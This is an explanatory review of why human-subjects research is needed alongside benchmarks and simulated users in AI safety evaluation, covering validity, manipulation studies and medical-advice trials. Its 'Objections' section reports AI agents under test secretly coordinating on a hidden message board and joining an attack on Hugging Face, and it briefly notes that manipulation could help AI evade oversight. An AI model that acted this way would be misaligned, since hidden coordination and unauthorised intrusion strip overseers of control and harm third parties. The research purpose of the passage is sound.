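# Human-subjects research in the evaluation of AI safety risks: what it adds to technical tests and what keeps researchers from doing it

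## What technical evaluation measures and what human-subjects research is

AI safety evaluation measures the harm an AI system could do or has already done. Developers publish results when they release a model, and regulators also rely on them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, under which benchmarks help identify models that pose a systemic risk. Most safety evaluations test the model itself, and far fewer study the people who use it.

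Suppose somebody asks a chatbot whether it is safe to stop taking an antidepressant. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the chatbot's answers. The rule might give this answer a pass if it tells the person to see a doctor first. Researchers who study users would find out whether people rang the doctor, stopped the tablets or ignored the answer after reading it. A chatbot may pass the benchmark while some of its readers stop the tablets anyway.

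Technical evaluation tests a system by its outputs or behaviour, without measuring effects on people. Human-subjects research collects data directly from people.

### Tests on the model

In a typical safety benchmark, researchers give the model a set of prompts and mark each reply as harmful or harmless. The score is the share of replies that pass. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use such pass–fail proportions as their main or only measure. It also found that 81% cover only risks that the designers had defined in advance, such as toxic language or familiar jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards).

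Red teaming is less scripted. People or other language models deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and they sometimes find failures that nobody had thought to list. But Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* that such campaigns assume a malicious user, so they reveal little about harm to users who have no malicious intent.

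Language models now do much of the work in these tests. Some serve as automated judges, which mark another model's replies, and others as simulated users, which are instructed to play a person. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses both. Each of its 809 metrics describes a behaviour that a model should or should not show. For example, a model should guide a student towards a solution rather than simply hand it over. A simulated teenager or adult holds a six-turn conversation with the model under test, and a judge model decides whether the behaviour appeared. Ten models were tested in a total of 48,540 conversations, six per metric for each model. They showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. Where human experts reviewed the verdicts, their majority view matched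 the judge's in 83.3% of cases.

These scores are informative about how models behave. But despite the word "humans" in the title, no real user took part, so the scores cannot show whether any teenager learned less.

Technical tests dominate largely because they are fast, cheap and repeatable. A developer can run the same benchmark on every new model, whereas a six-month study of users would still be under way when the next version came out. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) add that AI practitioners already know and favour benchmarks, and that outsiders can reach most models through a public interface. They also note that human raters are slow, costly and sometimes at risk from reading disturbing material. Developers save further effort by reusing tests. Rauh and colleagues trace one test of sentiment bias that was introduced in 2019.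 OpenAI used a modified version in its GPT-3 paper, DeepMind then ran it with more prompts on Gopher, and Google drew on those prompts for PaLM 2.

Benchmark scores can mislead when a test is reused to measure something broader than it was designed for. Winogender and WinoBias began as tests of a narrow grammatical skill, working out which person a pronoun refers to, but developers now commonly use them to assess social bias in general. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes a second problem, that major laboratories often present benchmark results as signs of progress on safety even though safety scores often rise simply because models become more capable.

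### Research on people

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) defines human research as collecting data directly from people to study how AI systems affect individuals and society. Its examples are interviews, surveys, behavioural experiments, fieldwork, the analysis of social media, and participatory design, in which the people concerned help to shape a system or a study.

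The definition requires researchers to collect data from people in order to learn something about people. This excludes a good deal of work in which people only help to train or test a model. Annotators label training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's replies, and developers train the model towards the ones the raters prefer; Bo and colleagues describe the rater here as a training signal. Human red teamers are likewise part of the test. Any of these people can become research subjects if somebody studies them. A researcher might interview annotators about the effect of reading violent text all day, or record how difficult red teamers find it to use a model maliciously.

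The field's terminology can make it hard to distinguish technical evaluation from human-subjects research. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation for language models, uses "human-based evaluation" for work such as having annotators score chatbot replies for harm, bias or misinformation. The annotators judged the model, but nobody measured how the replies affected them.

Chat logs are hard to classify because they record real people, but in conversations that took place before any researcher was involved. Bo and colleagues told their survey participants that work on existing human-made datasets did not count as human-subjects research, yet their definition includes social media analysis, which often uses such datasets. Ibrahim and colleagues call log analysis "retrospective" evaluation and accept it as a way to study interaction.

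It seems best to classify a study of chat logs by what the analyst wants to learn from them. A company that counts how often its model gave forbidden replies is doing technical evaluation with real prompts. Researchers who trace how users' own messages change over several months are studying people, though only indirectly, since a log records nothing after the user closes the window. If they also question the same users, the study is clearly human-subjects research. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a project that paired an analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of users' emotional well-being.

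### Kinds of validity

Trust in a result from either kind of work should depend on the result's validity. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues imagine a student who becomes emotionally dependent on an AI companion. The student talks to it every day for months and gradually comes to rely on it for comfort and decisions, even though each of its replies would pass a standard safety test.

Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is said to measure. A benchmark designer might count how often the chatbot tells users that it misses them. That count measures clingy language, and it is evidence about dependence only if somebody has shown that clingy language makes people dependent. Hours of use would also be a doubtful measure, because some heavy users could give up the chatbot without distress. Questions about distress and neglected friendships are better measures of dependence.

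Benchmarks often fail to measure what they are meant to. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) mention a test of harmful stereotyping whose word pairs included "Norwegian" and "salmon", which has no obvious link to harm. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks in which 21.7% did not define the phenomenon they were meant to measure.

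Internal validity is whether a study's design supports its claim that one thing caused another. If a survey shows that the heaviest users of a companion are also the loneliest, the companion may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out. A randomized controlled trial deals with this problem by assigning people to use the chatbot or not by chance, so that the groups differ at the outset only by luck. (Weidinger and colleagues use "internal validity" differently, for whether a test captures the whole of a construct or only part of it.)

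External validity is whether a result holds for other people, settings, times and AI models. The results of a month-long trial of American adults using one chatbot may not hold for fourteen-year-olds, or for the model that later replaces it. Ecological validity, one part of external validity, is whether the conditions of the study resemble real use. Participants paid to chat for five minutes a day are in a different position from somebody who opens the app at two in the morning because they have nobody else to talk to. Chat logs have high ecological validity, but their internal validity is low because researchers didn't assign users to different conditions.

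### Three layers of evaluation, and how few reach the people

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a useful framework for where these methods fit. They borrow from safety engineering the principle that accidents in complex systems come from interactions among parts, including people, so testing each part separately is not enough. Their framework divides evaluation into three layers, each of which takes in more context than the last.

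They use misinformation to illustrate the layers. At the capability layer, evaluators test whether a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is reading, for what purpose, and whether the application labels the text as synthetic. At the systemic impact layer, they study how public knowledge and trust in shared media change when millions of people use the system, which depends partly on institutions such as fact-checkers. The layers are not stages, so evaluators can work on all of them at once.

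Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations they knew of, up to 10 October 2023, that had been used on generative AI systems, to see how much work existed at each layer. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) gives each layer's share.

| Layer | Object of study | Main methods | Share of evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model, its outputs and its training data | Benchmarks, adversarial testing, human annotation | 85.6% |
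| Human interaction | People using the system, and effects on them | Behavioural experiments, user research, passive monitoring of use | 9.1% |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy, the natural environment | Pilot studies, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations | 5.3% |

Human-subjects research can therefore make up at most about one in seven of these evaluations. The true share is probably lower, because forecasts and simulations need no participants, and passive monitoring, like the analysis of chat logs, may not count as human-subjects research. The figures also count published evaluations regardless of how often they are run. This overstates the share of human studies among evaluations actually run, because benchmarks are reused on many models and experiments with users seldom are.

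Rauh and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, extended the review to more than 200 evaluations published by 15 December 2023. They again found that studies beyond the capability layer were rare overall, though more common for socioeconomic and environmental harms and for threats to human autonomy.

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), a later count, examined 791 measures from 257 papers on whether AI systems live up to ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. Of these measures, 57.3% concern the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the interaction between user and output, with some measures in more than one group. The 25.4% does not show growth from the earlier 9.1%, because the database search ended in August 2023 and the principles include trust, which researchers study almost entirely through users and which accounts for 81 of the 201 interaction measures.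 More importantly, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as the model, to a harm that users later experienced.

Reuel and colleagues studied newer material, 186 reports that developers issued at release and 248 later sources, but excluded effects on people and society. McKee, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, puts studies involving human data at about 9% of papers at two large AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, from 2021 to 2023, but that figure covers AI research of every kind. The 2023 shares are therefore still the clearest indication, though they are three years old. Bo and colleagues report a recent rise in experiments on emotional reliance and on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, so the share may be higher today.

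### Two research communities

Research on AI harms comes from two communities, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety grew out of the worry of writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that a highly capable AI could escape human control. From the mid-2010s it became a technical field concerned with making systems do what their designers intend. AI ethics has its roots in the social study of technology and grew as deployed systems caused visible harms. It concentrates on fairness, accountability, transparency and the experience of the people affected. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. This divide matters for method because interviews and participatory studies are better established in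 ethics than in safety, according to Bo and colleagues' survey of 93 researchers from across the field.

An early call for human-subjects research came from within AI safety. In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, published "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists". They argued that if developers train AI systems on human judgements, the result depends on how well people judge, and people have biases and gaps in their knowledge. One proposed training method was debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Language models were then too weak to argue about anything difficult, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters as well as the judge. Experimenters could then find out whether the honest side tends to win and what makes somebody a good judge. The participants would be research subjects, but the aim was to learn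 whether human judgement is good enough to train AI systems on, which is a separate question from how a finished chatbot affects the people who talk to it.

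## The argument that some AI harms can only be measured in people

Irving and Askell wanted to study people as judges of AI systems. The argument for studying people as users starts from the nature of the harm. Ibrahim and colleagues make most of this argument in their paper on interaction harms, which arise from a person's exchanges with an AI system, often over months. Filled in slightly, their reasoning has four steps:

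1. Some harms are changes in a person, such as a false belief, a lost skill, a new dependence or a worse decision.
2. A model's output is at most one cause of such a change.
3. A test of outputs therefore measures the harm only if somebody has established how outputs of that kind affect people.
4. Establishing this takes data from people.

If the steps hold, nobody can measure these harms without human-subjects research at some stage. An automated test could still measure them if it builds on earlier studies of people.

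The argument does not cover every harm. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that tests of single outputs work well for toxic or illegal content, where evaluators only need to classify the content. Sexual images of children are a clear example. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that such material does harm even when everybody knows it is synthetic. Evaluators who find that a model will produce it don't need to study viewers. Dependence on a companion chatbot is different because it can't be identified from any single reply.

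A model's output is only one cause of what a user does, since two people can read the same reply and act differently. New data may still be needed to predict what a flattering chatbot does to its users, although a sceptic could argue that decades of psychological research on flattery and persuasion are enough. That research also depended on studying people, mostly in their dealings with other people, and its findings may not carry over to a chatbot that is available at all hours. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still have little understanding of how AI manipulation works, or of whether AI systems are as good at inducing false beliefs as true ones.

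### Where tests of outputs fall short

Ibrahim and colleagues criticise current evaluations for being static, assuming one kind of user, and having weak construct validity for interaction harms. Evaluators need human participants to address only part of this criticism.

A static test gives the model one prompt and scores one reply. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% relied on such isolated exchanges. These tests miss behaviour that appears late in a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work in which models sometimes expressed humanlike desires only after several turns. Longer automated conversations would catch this, and some benchmarks already use them. Gradual change in the user is harder to detect. A slight bias in one answer to a recruiter may do little, but the same bias in hundreds of answers could change who gets an interview. Researchers have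 to examine the recruiter's decisions to detect that effect.

Researchers build the assumption of a single kind of user into their tests when they write the prompts themselves or pay online workers to do so, and then treat the results as if everybody used the model alike. But models respond differently to different people. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which models refused dangerous requests more or less often depending on who seemed to be asking, and showed more toxicity towards African American English than towards Standard American English. Testers can address this by varying the prompts, but that still won't show them how a reply that wouldn't bother a merely curious person affects somebody in a mental health crisis.

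The most important criticism concerns construct validity. Tests of outputs can measure what a model is able to produce, but its effect on people's perceptions and behaviour has to be measured separately. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that researchers connect the two by tracing how a model's properties shape its observable behaviour and how that behaviour then affects the user. For example, a model trained to please people might agree with its users too readily, and a user who hears nothing but agreement might stop asking friends for a second opinion.

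Researchers who set out the chain in advance know what to vary and what to record. They vary the model's behaviour and can then record changes in users' beliefs and feelings, what users do during and after the conversation, and the quality of what user and model produce together. Some of these data come from questionnaires and some from behaviour, such as how long people take to answer or how accurately they complete a task.

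Human participants alone do not make a study suitable. Ibrahim and colleagues also call an experiment static if people read one AI-written message and then report their opinion. Such an experiment can show an immediate effect but miss a dependence that takes months to form.

### Manipulation as an example

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a chatbot manipulates its users. They have annotators check 1,000 replies, who find manipulative language, such as guilt-tripping or false urgency, in 120, or 12%. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, identifying manipulative language in a response does not confirm that it influences users' decisions.

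Counting the outputs that annotators mark as harmful can also understate the harm. Bengio and colleagues list an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of biased AI suggestions. The participants' beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of participants detected the bias. An annotator who read the suggestions one at a time might have marked none of them as harmful.

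The definition of manipulation also supports this argument. Bengio and colleagues define it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. To show that manipulation took place, researchers therefore need to know whether the person changed and whether they understood what caused the change. Researchers can't learn either from the text of the AI's reply. A suitable study would compare people who received the suspect replies with people who received neutral ones, measure their views before and after, and ask what they had noticed.

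A developer may want a model never to attempt manipulation, whether or not the attempt works, and counting manipulative replies is the right way to check that. But the count does not measure harm, because a model with few replies marked as manipulative could change more minds than a cruder model with many.

### From concept to measurement

Evaluators often choose a test before they have decided exactly what they want to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the evaluation of generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind that social scientists have long faced with abstract and disputed concepts such as ideology and democracy. They adapt a framework by Adcock and Collier that separates four levels:

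| Level | Meaning | Example: text that demeans social groups |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The full range of meanings people attach to an idea | Everything that anyone might call demeaning, about any group |
| Systematized concept | An explicit definition tied to things one can observe | Chosen groups, and listed patterns such as likening a group to animals or a disease |
| Measurement instruments | The procedures that produce the numbers | Guidelines for annotators and a rule for adding up their counts |
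| Measurements | The numbers themselves | The number of such patterns in a set of outputs |

The explicit definition lets non-engineers join the debate. In this example, members of the chosen groups might object that the list leaves out the familiar pattern of calling people with disabilities "inspirational".

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to the instruments. For example, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only in broad terms. The paid online workers who helped build them had to rely on their own understanding, and could disagree about whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype.

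This framework alone does not show that evaluators need research subjects. Demeaning text is a property of outputs, so measuring it well requires good definitions and careful annotators. But an explicit definition of an effect on people, such as emotional dependence, has to include facts about the user.

Wallach and colleagues also describe several ways to check a measure, and two matter most here. Convergent validity is agreement with other validated measures of the same or a similar concept. Predictive validity is the ability to predict outside events that should be related to the concept. If a safety benchmark is meant to track harm to users, the natural check is whether models with worse scores leave their users worse off, which requires data on users.

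A review of benchmark papers indicates that designers often do not check whether their benchmarks measure what they are meant to. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started from 46,114 conference papers and had 29 experts assess the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Where a paper defined what it was measuring, the definition was contested in 47.8% of cases, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, a generous count that includes papers merely suggesting that their design better captured what users want. The review found that 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of these benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning or coding, and only 8.1% concern alignment,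 so the figures describe general habits in the field.

Yu and colleagues describe safety benchmark scores as a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Designers first reduce an abstract idea of safety to a set of prompts, then reduce the model's replies to a number. Either step can make the score a poorer measure of the harm. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users' exposure to harm has not necessarily halved, because nobody has validated the scale against what happens to users. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they examined distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those justify the distinction by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

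Yu and colleagues also built a demonstration benchmark that follows their recommendations. It tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, and combines the failure rates with estimates of how many teenagers ask for such advice. The researchers estimate that about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations a month about self-injury receive an inadequate response. In scenarios about suicide attempts, the "potential-harm burden" of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol was about 14 times as high as that of Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5, although both models fell below the standard for a good response in 12.5% of cases. The gap mostly reflects ChatGPT's much larger estimated share of teenage users, 59% against 3% for Claude.

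These estimates are more useful than a pass rate alone because they show where many teenagers may be receiving poor replies. But Yu and colleagues state that the indicator does not estimate the number of people harmed. To find that out, researchers would have to follow teenagers who had received the replies.

### The precedent of explainable AI

Researchers' assumptions about how AI affects people can be wrong, as happened in explainable AI, a field that develops ways to show users why a system reached its answer. A loan-assessment system might, for instance, highlight the details that counted most. Researchers developed these methods assuming that people would work better with a system whose reasons they could see. Experiments then found that explanations can increase over-reliance and lead to worse decisions, according to Bo and colleagues, who cite Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Kaur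 and colleagues (2024).

A loan officer might question an unexplained recommendation to reject an applicant but accept the same recommendation when it comes with a plausible reason, even if the system is wrong. Testing the explanation alone would not reveal this problem, because an explanation can accurately describe how the system works and still persuade someone to trust a wrong answer.

Warning labels on AI-generated content are a more recent example of a safeguard whose value depends on how people react. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which labels raised participants' accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people still missed them. They add that labelling has not proved effective at reducing manipulation. A technical check could have shown only that the labels were present and correctly worded. Bengio and colleagues also report growing evidence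 of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough, among people using generative AI for tasks.

These examples show that an assumed effect on people can turn out to be weak or even the opposite of what designers expected, but they do not show how often this happens. Bo and colleagues worry that AI safety researchers will repeat the mistake on a larger scale by investing in technical remedies for harms that nobody has yet studied properly in people. The warning is plausible, but the history of one field is not enough to establish it.

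### Objections

Some of the most serious risks do not involve a user. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a difficult cybersecurity test, as Axios reported in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Roughly 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises to understand what the agents had done. The main evidence for such an inquiry is the agents' behaviour, and a survey of chatbot users would have contributed nothing to it.

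This objection refutes the view that all safety evaluation should involve human subjects, but it doesn't refute the four steps, which concern only harms that are changes in people. The two kinds of risk can also overlap. Bengio and colleagues mention that manipulative content could help an AI system evade human oversight. They also mention that people whose decision-making skills have declined may supervise AI systems less well, though they call the wider effects of such a decline highly speculative. In these cases researchers would need to test both the system and its supervisors.

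Researchers also cannot run a trial with human extinction as the outcome, or ethically set out to make a group of teenagers dependent on a chatbot. They can sometimes study a smaller step on the way to the harm, such as whether novices get further with a dangerous task when they have AI help, or whether a supervisor notices that an agent is hiding something. But they would still have to judge how much they can infer about the harm itself from a result about that step.

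Demanding proof of harm in people before taking precautions would therefore be a mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, and it did not require measuring the harm itself.

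The most important practical objection is that studies of users are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model. Ibrahim and colleagues offer a partial answer, based on work from 2025. Once experiments with people have linked a model behaviour to an effect, evaluators can check for that behaviour with a quick automated test. For example, if a trial showed that clingy language makes people dependent, counting such phrases in each new model's output would provide evidence about dependence.

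Such a validated proxy may not stay valid. Wallach and colleagues say researchers must check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context, such as another country or a chatbot that speaks aloud. Developers can also weaken the link between the proxy and the harm by training models to do well on the test. A model that has learned to avoid "I miss you" might keep users attached in other ways, so the count of such phrases would fall while dependence did not. Yu and colleagues raise the same concern about benchmarks in general, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Evaluators would need to repeat the human study from time to time, especially after a large change in the models or their users.

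Even so, the strongest version of the argument, that every measurement of an interaction harm needs new participants, fails because validated proxies are possible. It is more defensible to conclude that human-subjects research complements technical evaluation. Studies of people show which model behaviours matter and how much, and researchers can then use automated tests to check many models for those behaviours at low cost. For risks like the Hugging Face attack, researchers can rely mainly on technical evaluation.

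A final objection is that data from people can be poor too. The persuasion experiments that Bengio and colleagues review mostly measure how far participants agree with a statement before and after seeing AI-generated content. A change in their answers may not affect how they vote or spend money. Outside the laboratory, people also meet competing views, and being wrong has more serious consequences. These limits are a good reason to hold studies of people to the same standards of validity as benchmarks, but they do not justify testing outputs alone, because those tests are even further removed from the effect on people.

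### What the International AI Safety Report asks for

The *International AI Safety Report* lists the evidence missing for each risk but makes no policy recommendations. Bo and colleagues read the 2025 edition as a call for records of how much harm deepfakes do and for experiments on AI manipulation. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues point to many such experiments and now call for research on whether the effects persist under realistic conditions and on the role of systems that distribute content, such as social media platforms. They also call for interdisciplinary work on how people's relationships with AI change as they use it more closely and as developers train it to adapt to their psychology. They acknowledge that ethical concerns make realistic studies of manipulation difficult.

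Bengio and colleagues find major gaps in the research on human autonomy, by which they mean people's ability to form their own beliefs and make their own decisions. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in dealings with AI, and outsiders have little access to records of real conversations. Few studies have followed users long enough to detect cumulative effects, particularly among people who use chatbots heavily or for company.

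Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and what happens in real use. In one study they cite, models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only after release, but the example supports a narrower point, because the errors were visible in the models' replies and a better test of outputs could have found them without any users. Bengio and colleagues' broader request does require people. They write that to understand the risk in practice, evaluators must examine how different users interact with a deployed system and what consequences follow.

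## Benchmarks and simulated users compared with real people

A benchmark or a simulated user can replace a slower study of people only if its results predict what happens with real people. Researchers can check this by running a technical test and a human study on the same task. The main studies that do this date from 2026 and cover medical advice, customer service, and how readily people rely on an AI system's answer or argue with it.

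### A trial of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about their symptoms. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read one or two of ten short medical scenarios as though the symptoms were their own. They then chose one of five options, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

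Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right service. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to each model.

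| Stage | Share naming at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% (GPT-4o), 67.0% (Llama 3), 73.2% (Command R+) |
| Participant's final answer after using a model | Under 34.5% |

About 26 percentage points disappeared between the first stage and the second, and at least 34 more between the second and the third.

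The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The chatbots did not significantly improve or worsen people's choice of where to seek care, which matters more for a patient's safety. About 43% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing and 56.3% for the models alone. People in every group tended to think the case less serious than the doctors did.

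Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see where the conversations went wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Doctors learn to ask for missing details because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Several participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest.

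The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, a model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. Another model recommended both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number. In the worst example, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

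The loss of correct conditions between the conversation and the final answer is harder to explain. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. The scoring probably accounts for some of this loss, since a shorter list has fewer chances to include a correct condition. Two participants seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them mentioned how confident it seemed. Thirty transcripts are too few to show how common these problems were.

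### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. The first was MedQA, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the results of the people who had used that model.

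The benchmark scores were higher than the human results in all 30 combinations of model and scenario for naming conditions, and in 26 of 30 for choosing a service. This is unsurprising, because an exam question supplies the relevant facts and includes the right answer among the options. The benchmark scores were also largely uncorrelated with the human results, which is a more serious problem because a developer could not have used them to work out which scenarios would go badly. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. However, some of the scores came from very few questions, including six on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, which would weaken any correlation.

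In the second test, the researchers simulated patients by instructing GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge. They gave it a scenario and had it consult one of the three chatbots before answering the same two questions. They ran ten conversations for each model and scenario, 300 in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right service in 57.3%. Real participants did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively.

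The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one. A simulation like this cannot show that a chatbot works for some people and fails for others.

Finally, the researchers tested whether scenarios that went well for simulated patients also went well for people. For each model, they fitted a line predicting human accuracy from simulated accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that human accuracy rose by one point for every point of simulated accuracy. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a service, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions.

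These slopes are imprecise because each line had only ten points, one per scenario. For people using GPT-4o, the slope for naming conditions could plausibly be anywhere from −0.35 to 0.33. The slope for choosing a service would be low even if the simulation put the scenarios in the right order, because the simulated results jumped between 0% and 100%, while averages over many different people vary less. The results rule out a close match between simulated and real patients, but not a modest one. They show more clearly that the simulation overstated how well people would do.

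The human trial followed a preregistered plan, but the researchers added the tests without people afterwards, so those comparisons are exploratory. The trial also has limits. The participants weren't ill. Someone with a real headache can describe it in more detail than a written scenario does and has more reason to ask carefully, although fear might make them worse at it. The ten scenarios covered common conditions, and people might need a chatbot more for rare ones. The most obvious limit is that all three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit.

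### Later systems and signs of benefit

Researchers do not yet seem to have published a randomized trial that compares members of the public using 2026 models with people using no AI, but several more recent studies address parts of the problem.

A chatbot could ask about symptoms that patients leave out. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested this with 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, either with the standard questions that doctors learn or with questions the model chose.

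The four interviewing versions were more accurate than the user-led one, by 27.6% on average. Accuracy means the correct diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. Standard questions and the model's own questions worked about equally well, with accuracy of 77.5% and 72.1%. In a sample of 517 cases, the chatbot's list was also more accurate than lists doctors made from the same transcripts, though doctors normally question patients themselves.

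This is good evidence that better questions can reduce the first loss in Bean and colleagues' trial. It does not address the second loss, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not what users concluded from them. The study also had no group without AI, and only 1,228 participants (about 9%) reported a diagnosis from a healthcare professional that the researchers could compare with the chatbot's.

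Another approach is to teach the users. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. Everyone consulted a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o mini, but a randomly chosen half first watched short video lessons on skills such as how to begin and end a conversation. Raters who did not know which group a conversation came from scored how aware the person was of their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without. The lessons raised scores twice as much for people aged 40 or over as for younger people. Because both groups used the chatbot, the trial shows that the lessons helped but not whether the chatbot did.

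Li and colleagues had earlier tried the lessons on virtual patients, where the gain in health awareness was 1.25. That test correctly predicted that the lessons would help, but if the two scores are comparable, it overstated the benefit by about a factor of two.

Professionals may get more from these systems, but they can also trust them too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects in an experiment with 46 licensed physicians who assess skin complaints. The invitation described the study as an evaluation of a decision-support tool but did not mention that the model's answers or citations were wrong on some questions. A study that used only correct answers would have shown the improvement but not the false reliance.

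Tests of the newest consumer products have mostly left users out. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give the public health guidance, including how urgently to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases and found that the system underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. A follow-up without human participants, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that such failure rates depend partly on how the test presents the cases. Both may be right about the model, but neither can show how often a person with chest pain would describe it badly or ignore good advice.

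### Simulated customers

Simulated users are especially common in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as talk. In τ-bench, a popular benchmark, an agent handles customer requests for an online shop or an airline. A language model plays a customer who wants, for instance, to return an order or change a flight. The agent passes if the company's database ends up in the correct state and the customer has received any information they asked for. Two research teams replaced the simulated customer with people and left the rest of the test unchanged.

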